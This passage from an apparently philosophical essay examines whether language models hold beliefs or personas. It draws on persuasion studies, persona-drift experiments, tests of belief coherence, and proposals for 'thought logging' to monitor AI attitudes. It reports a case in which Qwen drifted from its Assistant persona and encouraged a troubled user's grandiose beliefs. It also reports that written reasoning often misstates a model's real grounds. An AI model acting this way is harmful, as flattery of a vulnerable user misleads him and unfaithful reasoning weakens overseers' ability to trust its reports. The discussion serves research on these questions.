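After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position 54.7% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them with information, the rates were 72.7% and 27.2%. Reading had less effect. It changed Grok 4's answers most often, 27.2% of the time, and GPT-5's 13.5% of the time. When GPT-5 did its own research, its answers changed only 1.7% of the time. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently twice.

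Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied an opinion, as booking a vegan restaurant might. After the debates, Claude's choices changed 40.0% of the time, more often than its stated opinions did. This counts against the idea that Claude was only conceding out of politeness. For GPT-5 and Claude, stated opinions changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while choices kept changing as the conversation got longer.

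These figures describe opinions, whereas *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures the character a model is playing. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each model, they subtracted the network's average activity over all the roles from its average activity as the Assistant. The result is a direction, and a reply's position along it shows how much the network's activity resembles the Assistant's.

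They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The models drifted well away from the Assistant only when the user had emotional troubles or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. In one such conversation, Qwen 3 32B at first hedged about its own awareness, but by the end it was telling the user, whose relatives were worried, that he was a pioneer. When the researchers replayed the conversation and kept the network's activity from falling below the Assistant's typical level, Qwen no longer encouraged him.

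On the instance-persona view, something like Aura had replaced the Assistant by the end of that conversation, whereas on the virtual instance view, one believer had changed its character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the comparison with Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became impulsive and rude after an iron rod went through his head. Most people think the same man survived the accident with a different personality, though his friends said he was no longer Gage. He kept his memories, and the later Qwen could likewise draw on everything the earlier one had computed.

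Defenders of the instance-persona can reply that we count Gage as one man because of his body, and a chatbot has no body. They can also say that a single set of beliefs and desires predicts Qwen's whole conversation rather badly, while two sets in succession predict it much better. Congdon complains that the notion of quasi-belief is of limited use because a one-line instruction to act as a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs. If the villain is a new believer, no believer's quasi-beliefs have been inverted, but this reply works only if the model realizes the villain and does not merely play it.

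Keeling and Street would judge whether a character is still the same one by how it changed. In their view, a character that drifts gradually remains the same, as a child remains the same person when she grows up, while a prompt that transforms it at once may replace it with a new one. Speed seems a poor guide by itself, because one decisive fact can change a person's mind in a moment, and a long series of small steps can end in a character that shares nothing with the first. It matters more whether the earlier beliefs, together with what the user said, explain the later ones.

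Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the Assistant, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just said than on where it was before, although the user's message also depends on the conversation so far. This is some evidence against the view that a model stays in a persona once it has adopted it. In another conversation, Qwen played a broker who deals in inside information, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the Assistant. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs.

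### Persuaded or replaced

That result has two natural interpretations. Qwen may have been a single speaker in two minds about the passport, or the Assistant and the broker may each have had an even chance of answering. The same choice arises for Anna's chatbot. Suppose that two characters could answer her, a sceptic who says yes to the ban 5% of the time and a believer who says yes 95% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the believer answers, then:

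P(yes) = 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

At the start *p* is 0.1, and the chatbot says yes 14% of the time. An hour later *p* is 0.8, and it says yes 77% of the time. Neither character has changed its opinion, but a single speaker would produce the same figures if its credence in the ban rose from 0.14 to 0.77 and it said yes with probability equal to its credence.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formal model of how *p* might rise. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered as, say, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. They then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. In their model, the examples are evidence about which character is speaking, and after *N* of them:

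ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + γ*N*^(1 − α)

Here *b* reflects how likely the character was to begin with, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. With *b* = −2.2, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, *p* starts at 0.10 and reaches 0.40 after 4 examples, 0.62 after 9 and 0.80 after 16. *p* rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when plotted against *N*^(1 − α), here the square root of the number of examples. The researchers could also shift *b* by pushing the network's activity towards or away from the character. On data they had held back, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities.

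Bigelow and colleagues call *p* the model's belief in the character, which is a belief about who is speaking, not about plastics. Their close fit doesn't show that characters were replacing one another, because a single speaker who weighed *N* arguments for the ban by the same formula would produce the same curve. They also assume that each character always gives its characteristic answer, so that *p* is the probability of that answer, and they fit their formula to averages over many contexts.

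Several answers from the same conversation might distinguish the two interpretations, although averages cannot. Suppose we ask Anna's chatbot ten questions on which the sceptic and the believer usually differ, and each character again gives the believer's answer 5% or 95% of the time. We run this many times from the same point, with *p* at 0.8. Both interpretations predict an average of 7.7 believer's answers out of ten. If one of two characters speaks throughout each run, about 80% of the runs will average 9.5 such answers and about 20% will average 0.5. If a single speaker gives the believer's answer to each question independently with probability 0.77, only about 0.2% of runs will have three or fewer.

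In statistical terms, the replacement account predicts that any two answers will have a correlation of:

*p*(1 − *p*)(0.95 − 0.05)² / [P(yes)(1 − P(yes))]

This is about 0.73 when *p* is 0.8, and the single speaker's answers would have a correlation of zero.

The questions need some care. A single speaker who has just said that a ban would clean up the beaches will want to be consistent, so it will probably also say that cities should have one. That would produce a correlation without a second character. The questions should therefore have no bearing on each other, and the characters should differ on them anyway. In a conversation that is drifting towards Aura, for example, one could ask about the plastics ban and then whether the chatbot remembers its other users. Asking each question in its own copy of the conversation would avoid the pressure to be consistent, but it would also destroy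 the evidence, because a different character might answer in each copy. (Branching a conversation is more useful for the sixteen questions about one patient.)

The replacement account would have an odd consequence even if the correlation were strong. As in the game of twenty questions, no hidden fact distinguished the runs in which Qwen was about to refuse the passport request, because all the runs were identical up to that point. It was therefore indeterminate, not just unknown, whether the Assistant or the broker was about to speak. On the instance-persona view, the random choice of a word or two then settled which believer existed. The virtual instance view avoids this consequence because it counts one believer throughout, which had not yet decided about the passport.

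## Sixteen questions about one patient: whether a single belief predicts the answers

A 70-year-old man has no diabetes, high blood pressure or history of heart disease. We ask a language model how likely he is to have chronic kidney disease, and it answers 20%. In a second conversation we ask whether he should be screened for it, and in a third whether to accept a bet that he has it. A single credence may determine all three answers. Or the model may produce each answer separately, in which case it would be misleading to speak of its belief about whether he has the disease.

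In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the machine learning researcher Bryan Wilder tested this on nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They wrote 16 prompts about each of 500 people from an American health survey, 500 positions in Werewolf (a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are), and 500 pairs of conditions from social science experiments. For one pair, the model had to judge whether reading about a rising stock market, rather than about mobile phone networks, would make people think blue-collar workers were doing better.

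Three of the 16 prompts require an estimate of how likely the event is, given as a number, a step on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. Another requires a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve require a decision under stated conditions, for example that the patient should be screened if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Every prompt includes an instruction for the model to write out its reasoning first.

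### One hidden number per patient

Smolin and Wilder assign each patient a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's credence that the patient has the disease. If *q* is the probability that the model says yes to a particular yes-or-no prompt, their equation is:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*))

Both sides use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of about −1.39. The intercept α measures how readily the model answers yes to that prompt, and the slope β, which must be positive, measures how sharply the answer depends on *z*. With α = 1.39 and β = 1, the model answers yes half the time when *z* is 0.2 and 80% of the time when *z* is 0.5. With α = 6.93 and β = 5, it still answers yes half the time at 0.2, but the change around that point is much sharper, from 2% at 0.1 to 94% at 0.3. For the prompt that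 asks for a number, Smolin and Wilder assume the stated probability varies randomly around an average of exactly *z*.

Nobody observes *z* directly. Smolin and Wilder first fitted the intercepts and slopes on most of the patients. For each remaining patient, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They kept the equation simple because a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for turning it into answers were complicated enough.

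### How much the number predicts

For the strongest models, the concordance of these predictions was between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of patients with different answers that the prediction ranks correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers, but did much worse for weak models, whose decisions rose only loosely with *z*.

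Adding a second hidden number for each patient did not improve the predictions. This counts against the idea that a model states one estimate and acts on another, since a second number would have captured the difference. Smolin and Wilder also predicted decisions in a domain they had not used to fit the equations. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, while predictions for weaker models lost much more of their accuracy.

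With the best models, one question is nearly enough. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, subtracting the chance level of 0.50 would leave 0.40 and 0.37, a ratio of about 93%.

A number that predicts well might still not be a credence. A model might recommend screening for older patients because it gives more weight to missing the disease in them, not because it assigns them a higher risk. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that no observation could separate a preference that varies with the patient in this way from a belief about the patient, and they choose to count it as a belief. Smolin and Wilder's range of prompts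 makes that choice easier to defend, because such a preference would not explain why the model also accepts more bets that older patients are ill and states higher probabilities for them.

### Three ways to put the same decision

The twelve conditional prompts frame each decision in three ways. We can tell the model to screen the man if the probability of disease is at least 20%. We can say instead that missing the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy person. Or we can offer a bet that gains 4 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.

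Anyone who maximises expected value would accept the bet or screen the patient above the same value of *z*. If the bet gains *r* points, accepting it is worth *rz* − (1 − *z*) on average, which is positive when *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). If a missed case is *r* times as bad as a needless test, the expected harm is *rz* without screening and 1 − *z* with it, so the threshold is again 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

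Smolin and Wilder then compared these thresholds with the value of *z* at which each model switched. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the framing had little effect on it. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the framing, and often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder say that a dislike of risk could make this reasonable, but they suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that are not necessarily held as probabilities.

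Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found worse problems in six small models. They asked for a probability based on the evidence alone, then asked again in a new conversation that also included a decision and its payoffs. The models often chose an action that did not follow from the probability they gave alongside it, and that probability had also shifted from the original one. The shift is stronger evidence against a single belief, because payoffs should not change the probability. For example, the cost of helping a struggling student has no bearing on whether the student will drop out.

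Yamin and colleagues trained each model to give its original probabilities and the action that followed from them under the stated costs. This made the models substantially more coherent, including on subjects and framings that the training had left out. An interpretationist could say that the training gave them more definite beliefs. It did not make the beliefs more accurate, since it never used the true outcomes.

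### Moving the scale

Even a perfect fit to the yes-or-no decisions would not determine the credence. For example, the model with α = 1.39 and β = 1 switches at a credence of 0.2. If we add 1.39 to the log-odds of every patient's *z*, which multiplies the odds by 4, and subtract 1.39 from the intercept, the two changes cancel and the equation predicts the same decisions for every patient. But the intercept is now 0, so the model switches at a credence of 0.5.

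On the first interpretation, the model thinks that a patient at the switching point has a one in five chance of the disease, and it considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless test. On the second, it thinks the chance is even and minds the two errors equally. This is the trade-off between belief and desire that made the chatbot's agreement about Sydney hard to interpret. Here it affects only the scale, since both interpretations put the patients in the same order of risk. (One can also stretch the scale, by doubling every patient's log-odds and halving the slope.)

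In Smolin and Wilder's equations, only the assumption about stated probabilities prevents this. If the model says 20% on average, *z* has to be 0.2. But a model that habitually said 20% when its credence was 0.5 would produce the same data. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) gives a reason to doubt models' reports of confidence in their own answers, which may track commitment to the answer more than the chance that it is right. A stated probability that a patient is ill may not have this problem, because the model has not yet given an answer to be committed to.

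The payoffs in the prompts provide a partial check. Suppose a model's decisions match the stated costs when we take its stated probabilities at face value. The table gives such a model's thresholds, the thresholds after we multiply all the odds by 4, and how bad the model must consider a missed case for the shifted thresholds to make sense.

| Stated cost of a missed case (needless test = 1) | Threshold at face value | Threshold on the shifted scale | Cost the model must really use |
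|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 30.8% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 5% | 17.4% | 4.75 |

If the model uses the shifted scale, it must divide every cost we give it by four, value the winnings from every bet at a quarter of what we offer, and understate the odds by a factor of four whenever it reports a probability. No choice it makes could refute this interpretation, but the face-value interpretation needs none of these corrections and is clearly better for a model like GPT-5.6 Terra. The threshold prompts are less helpful than the costs and bets, because a model that says "20%" when it means an even chance might also understand "20%" that way in an instruction.

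For a model with strong framing effects, no single correction works. Suppose it recommends screening once its stated probability of illness reaches 20%, but accepts the equivalent bet only once that probability reaches 35%. It might have the credences it states and dislike betting, or it might understate its credences and give missed cases less weight than we asked. Its credence that a particular patient is ill may then be indeterminate within a fairly wide range, although it definitely considers one patient more likely to be ill than another.

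This check also assumes that models adopt the payoffs we state. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical diagnoses by GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used each model's choices and stated probabilities to estimate how heavily it penalized a missed case, a false alarm and a refusal to decide. All the models had trouble adopting penalties that the researchers specified, and none accurately described the penalties that best explained its choices. But these estimates also assume that the models stated their probabilities accurately. A model that followed the specified penalties but understated every risk by a fixed factor would appear to depart from them by that same factor.

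Accuracy can also fix the scale. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. They used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match how often the model was right. When the models could decline to answer, they behaved as if comparing this confidence with a threshold. The method resembles Davidson's principle of charity because it assumes that the model's confidence is about right on average. If a model were 90% sure of its answers but right 60% of the time, it would get a confidence of about 0.6, so the method can't reveal overconfidence of this kind.

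Kumaran and colleagues also pushed the activity of Gemma 3 27B in a direction associated with high confidence, and the model declined less often. Its choices alone would not show whether the push had raised its confidence or lowered its threshold, for the same reason that we can shift *z* and α together. In their statistical analysis, confidence accounted for most of the effect. But they calculated confidence from the same probabilities that determine whether the model declines, so the two explanations are probably less separate than this result implies.

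### Five lines of reasoning about the same man

Each of the 16 prompts starts again from the patient's profile, so the answers come from 16 different instances. The credence that predicts them all therefore seems to belong to the model, or at least to something larger than one conversation. To check how far individual instances depart from this credence, Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case and then branched the conversation.

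They chose 30 cases in each domain and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, each model wrote five pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without having to settle on a number. Smolin and Wilder then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning in its context. For example, this would happen if the averages for different pieces had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the answers after any one piece also had a standard deviation of 10 points, since 10²/(10² + 10²) is 1/2.

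With 20 pieces of reasoning per case, Smolin and Wilder also predicted a model's answers from other answers that followed either the same piece of reasoning or a different one. Predictions were generally better, sometimes by a large margin, when the answers followed the same piece. Predictions from answers that followed a different piece were still better than chance, as one would expect if instances of one model start from similar beliefs.

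They conclude that a model's beliefs change as it deliberates, and that it will sometimes be useful to attribute a belief to an instance. This seems right once the reasoning is in the context, but what the model believed beforehand is less clear. If one line of reasoning focuses on the man's age and leads to 25%, and another focuses on his normal blood pressure and leads to 10%, we could say that the model began with a credence of about 17% and moved up or down. We could also say that it began with no definite credence, only a tendency to form various ones, much as the chatbot in twenty questions tended to name various objects. Averaging the answers gives 17% in either case.

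### When words and actions disagree

Several studies have found that models act against their stated confidence, which seems hard to explain if a single belief produces both. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for their confidence in future events, then showed each model the odds from a forecasting site and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side its confidence implied in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models often chose the other side more than half the time. A failure to understand betting doesn't explain this, since GPT-4o bet perfectly on a fair coin.

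The odds were new information, so the models could reasonably have revised their estimates. But a forecaster who says 40% and then sees a market price of 70% should usually raise the estimate but keep it below 70%, and would still bet against the event. New information therefore explains smaller bets better than it explains bets on the wrong side.

Part of the explanation may be that betting on the correct side of a price requires a model's bets and stated probabilities to share a scale, while Smolin and Wilder's main test does not. They fit a separate intercept for each prompt, so a model that consistently acts as if events were more likely than it states can still score well. Pal and colleagues would count many of that model's bets as mistakes. In their data, the sides each model chose under two different betting goals had a correlation of about 90%. Bets that followed a stable estimate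 on a different scale from the stated one would produce this correlation, but so would a stable preference for certain kinds of bet. Pal and colleagues think poor measures of confidence and fragile behaviour are both likely causes.

The models' age and size matter too. Pal and colleagues tested older or smaller models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and Smolin and Wilder also found poor coherence in their weaker models. But age and size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

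Written reasoning probably accounts for more of the difference. Pal and colleagues took one of their measures of confidence from a one-letter answer, true or false, given without reasoning. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched on and off. They gave it data from which it could work out the probability of an outcome, asked for that probability, and separately asked for decisions at nine thresholds. If a model acts at every threshold up to 0.3 and at none from 0.4 upwards, its decisions reveal a credence between 0.3 and 0.4.

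With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's decisions always had a single switching point, and the credence they implied was close to the one it stated. With reasoning off, between 10% and 18% of its sets of decisions had no single switching point, and the two credences matched less well. When Sun and colleagues then told the model the probability and asked for the decision, it reliably chose correctly with reasoning on. With reasoning off, its choice agreed with the probability at most 90% of the time, which suggests that some of its inconsistency comes from failing to apply the costs rather than from a hidden second belief.

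In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's diagnosis contained information that its stated probability left out. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has concluded about a patient, then among patients with the same stated probability, those it diagnoses as ill should not turn out to be ill more often than the others. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis carried extra information. Adding it to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true outcome by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. However, the probabilities and diagnoses came from separate conversations, and even a coherent model will show some mismatch between its words and actions under those conditions.

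Yamin and colleagues take such a result to mean that the agent, if rational, knows more than it says. But if a model reasons afresh in each conversation, as in the branching experiment, the probability and the diagnosis are two noisy measurements of its assessment of the patient, and together they contain more information than either alone. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check using *z*, inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable models, a decision added very little information about the outcome beyond *z*. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that noise explains a good part of the earlier result.

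Passing this test would not have established the scale of the model's probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether actions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Both tests depend only on which patients get the same probability and which get higher ones, so a model that understated every risk by the same factor could pass both.

The remaining disagreement is largely about desires. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for declining, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 10/11, or about 91%. The models almost never declined, however high the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence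 of about 51%, and its choices matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to take on contracts were approximately rational, given the chances of success the models stated. But this analysis assumed that each model valued money in whatever way best fitted its choices, provided that more money was always better. Wang and colleagues assumed that the models valued points as the prompt specified. A model's choices will look more rational when an interpreter has more freedom in deciding which desires to attribute to it.

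Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's true confidence might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. But to justify answering under a penalty of 100, GPT-5-nano would need to be at least 99% sure of nearly every answer while claiming to be about half sure on average. More plausibly, the model has roughly the doubts it reports and doesn't care about losing points.

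## A log of an AI system's thoughts: whether there is one correct log

Chalmers proposes recording much more of what a model thinks than a single number for each patient. His method, thought logging, would use a separate program to monitor an AI system and keep a running list of what it believes, wants and supposes. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. Each entry could follow a format David Lewis suggested for Karl, giving the attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence that expresses the attitude's content.

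A complete log may be impossible. Someone who believes that it is hot outside arguably also believes that either it is hot outside or the moon is made of cheese, along with endlessly many other claims of that form. Chalmers would therefore log only active judgements, or only the attitudes that meet some test of importance. Ideally the log would also link each attitude to the system's reasons for it and to the mechanism behind it.

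A log of an AI system's thoughts must record more than which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log must also record the system's attitude toward what it represents, since a system that represents a war may only be supposing that the war has started, in order to work out what would follow.

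### What existing methods leave out

Causal tracing is a method for finding the part of a network that stores a fact. Researchers gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activity for the tower's name so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity at various layers to see which ones brought "Paris" back. When they retrained an important middle layer, they could make the model place the tower in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when they gave it "Rome has a tower called", which suggests that they had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is. Chalmers adds that the method handles only one fact at a time, which researchers must choose in advance, and doesn't yet cover goals.

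Probes can detect particular propositions as well as truth. In a network trained to play the board game Othello, a probe could detect whether a given square held a black tile. When researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile, so it was using the information. More recent probes detect names and countries separately and then match them, so they can detect propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But probes need labelled examples, which are easy to get for a board game and much harder to get for most of the things a model might think about. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals without already knowing what the system's goals are.

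A sparse auto-encoder needs no such labels during training. It is a second network that redescribes the language model's activity using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. The largest auto-encoder in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and Claude talked obsessively about the bridge when researchers amplified that unit. But most of these units seem to match concepts, and a log has to record whole thoughts. Some units may not even match concepts. For example, a unit that is active when the model flatters people might only mark a habit, since people can flatter others without having the concept of flattery.

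A reasoning model writes out its reasoning in sentences, which resemble a log that the system keeps for itself, but they often misstate why the model gave an answer and probably omit important attitudes. A system that doesn't reason in writing could produce similar text on request, but that text would not affect its behaviour.

### Several equally good logs

Better methods may overcome all of these problems, but they would not remove an objection made in *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a talk for the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. If several incompatible interpretations tie for best, interpretationism leaves no unique sequence of beliefs and desires for a log to record. The log's contents will then depend on its designers' choices. For the chatbot that agrees about Sydney, one log could record a sincere change of mind and another a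 wish to please. The talk concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

Chalmers's logging program could also use the system's algorithm and internal activity, which might settle the question about Sydney. But this doesn't answer the strongest version of the objection, from Quine and Putnam. They keep a system's internal states the same and vary what those states are taken to be about.

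### Three doors

Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls proxy functions Quine's favourite argument that nothing fixes what words refer to. A proxy function is a rule that replaces each object with another one. Suppose a language model looks after a house whose doors are, clockwise, the front door, the kitchen door and the garage door. It has an internal name for each door and one internal predicate to keep track of them. We can interpret these symbols in the obvious way, or take each name to refer to the next door clockwise and reinterpret the predicate to compensate.

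| Internal symbol | Obvious interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONT | the front door | the kitchen door |
| KITCHEN | the kitchen door | the garage door |
| GARAGE | the garage door | the front door |
| OPEN | is open | is the next door clockwise from an open door |

Suppose only the front door is open. On the obvious interpretation, "FRONT is OPEN" is true because the front door is open. On the swapped interpretation, it is true because it is about the kitchen door, which is next clockwise from the front door. "KITCHEN is OPEN" and "GARAGE is OPEN" are false on both interpretations. On the obvious one, they are false because the kitchen and garage doors are shut. On the swapped one, they are false because they are about the garage and front doors, each of which is next clockwise from a shut door.

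The two interpretations agree for all eight combinations of open and shut doors. In general, let π be the rule that replaces each object and π⁻¹ the rule that reverses the replacement. A name that referred to *a* now refers to π(*a*), and a predicate *F* is now true of *x* if π⁻¹(*x*) is *F*. The sentence "*a* is *F*" is now true if π⁻¹(π(*a*)) is *F*. Since π⁻¹(π(*a*)) is *a*, the sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "and", "not" or "some door" keep theirs too. There are six ways to assign three names to three doors, so there are five alternatives to the obvious interpretation. With ten objects there are 3,628,799. Tsvetkov counts an explosion of possible interpretations among the serious difficulties for reading beliefs and desires from neural networks.

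In this form, though, the argument is a weaker objection to thought logging than it seems. The swapped sentence "FRONT is OPEN" is true in exactly the same situations as the original. Some philosophers treat a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true, and on that view both logs attribute the same belief. The logs differ only if propositions are made up of concepts, roughly as sentences are made up of words. Even then, a homeowner who understood either log would shut the front door.

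Another kind of swap would send the homeowner to the wrong door. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers points out that one can rearrange the contents of beliefs and desires while keeping means-end rationality. This requires only that a system act in ways likely to satisfy its desires if its beliefs are true. Suppose the model sends the command that shuts the front door. We could interpret it as wanting the kitchen door shut, and believing that the kitchen door is open and that this command shuts it. Sending the command makes sense given those attitudes, but both beliefs are false, so the principle of charity counts against this interpretation.

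Swaps are harder to rule out among things that a system neither senses nor acts on. Chalmers discusses a puzzle about this from the philosopher Robbie Williams. A thinker's perception and action concern only a limited bubble around it, so one can rearrange the contents of its thoughts about everything outside the bubble. Williams responds by requiring the interpretation to make the thinker reasonable about evidence and even morality. Chalmers doubts that this requirement should help to fix content, because we can easily imagine amoral agents and, only a little less easily, agents who never learn from experience. The puzzle is worse for a model that has only read text, since almost everything it seems to think about lies outside its bubble.

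### What could connect a name to a door

Nimtz (2005) explains in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that Quine and Davidson also need the claim that only use determines reference. Most replies reject this claim.

The obvious addition is a causal constraint, under which FRONT refers to the front door if a sensor on that door controls whether "FRONT is OPEN" is active. Putnam anticipated this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that any new constraint only adds more words to the theory, and that those words can be reinterpreted too. A swapped interpretation could therefore also swap the meaning of "cause". Chalmers replies in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* that a constraint can help to fix reference simply by being true, whether or not it is part of anyone's theory. In this example, a wire runs from the front door to the computer whatever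 anyone means by "cause".

A model trained on text has no such wire to most of what it discusses. It is connected to doors through people who saw doors and wrote about them. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, defends the view that this kind of connection can be enough for a model's words to refer to things, using Saul Kripke's idea that a name can refer to something through a chain of earlier uses. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects to a similar argument because a word's history does not generally explain what the word refers to. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that Putnam required speakers to have certain intentions, such as intending to refer to the same stuff as other people who use the word. This would be a problem for thought logging, because the logging program would have to identify the model's intentions before it could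 determine what the model was thinking about.

The causal reply is more convincing when the model is directly connected to the things its thoughts are about. A text-trained model that looks after a house presumably receives sensor readings in its context, and those readings depend on the doors. Its thoughts about the front door may therefore have more definite content than its thoughts about doors in Lisbon.

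Lederman and Mahowald describe another account, proposed by Piantadosi and Hill, in which meanings consist in relations among concepts. A model could learn many such relations from text. But the swap preserves them all, since the model makes the same inferences with FRONT and OPEN under either interpretation. So these relations alone can't determine which door FRONT refers to.

Lewis preferred another constraint, that words refer, other things being equal, to more natural things, meaning roughly those that are easier to define in terms of fundamental physics. So "green" means green rather than "green until a certain date and blue afterwards". Likewise, "is open" is a better interpretation of OPEN than "is the next door clockwise from an open door". This constraint carries over easily to a model trained on text, because naturalness does not depend on how the model learned. But it doesn't rule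 out the interpretation on which the model thinks the kitchen door is open, because that interpretation uses the ordinary predicate "is open" and a kitchen door is no less natural than a front door.

Chalmers also doubts that naturalness can overrule what informed people would say after reflection. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. He thinks naturalness mostly matters because it is already part of what people mean by words like "gold". Naturalness might still settle cases where what people are disposed to say leaves a word's meaning open.

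Chalmers (2021) sets out his own two-tier account in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. A few basic concepts get their content from something other than inference, such as perception, and the rest get theirs from their role in inference. A symbol means "and", for example, if the system infers A-and-B from A together with B, and infers each of them from A-and-B. The account also gives him an answer to Williams's puzzle. Once perception has fixed what "one metre apart" means, a thinker can combine such distances to think about something 200 metres away, well outside its bubble.

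It is unclear what would provide the basic tier for a model trained only on text. Chalmers suspects that consciousness has a central role in fixing some basic concepts, but thought logging was supposed to avoid disputes about consciousness by using a notion of attitude broad enough to cover a thermostat. Basic contents might instead come from what a system's states tracked during learning. A language model learned to predict words, so its basic contents might then be about words. Chalmers says it is tricky to determine whether such models think mainly about words or also about the world. Logical and mathematical concepts are more promising candidates for the basic tier, because they may get their content from inference alone. A log of the steps in a model's proof could therefore be more determinate than a log of its thoughts about doors. Models that take images as input may also have something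 closer to perception of shapes and colours.

### Believing that a door is open, or only acting as if it is

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a different problem. States other than beliefs may also meet conditions like Herrmann and Levinstein's, which researchers often treat as enough for an internal state to count as a belief. One such state is acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. The house model might treat the front door as open whenever the sensor is faulty, because checking takes little effort and a burglary would be a serious loss.

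Friedman and Duede would distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the stakes. A belief that the door is open should change with the evidence but not with the value of the silver in the hall, while an acceptance may change with the value of the silver. The result would affect whether a log should list a judgement or something closer to a supposition. They doubt that current probes can make such fine distinctions, and they worry that probes depend on the researchers' own categories, since classifying an Othello board by colour gives very different results from classifying it by whose turn it is.

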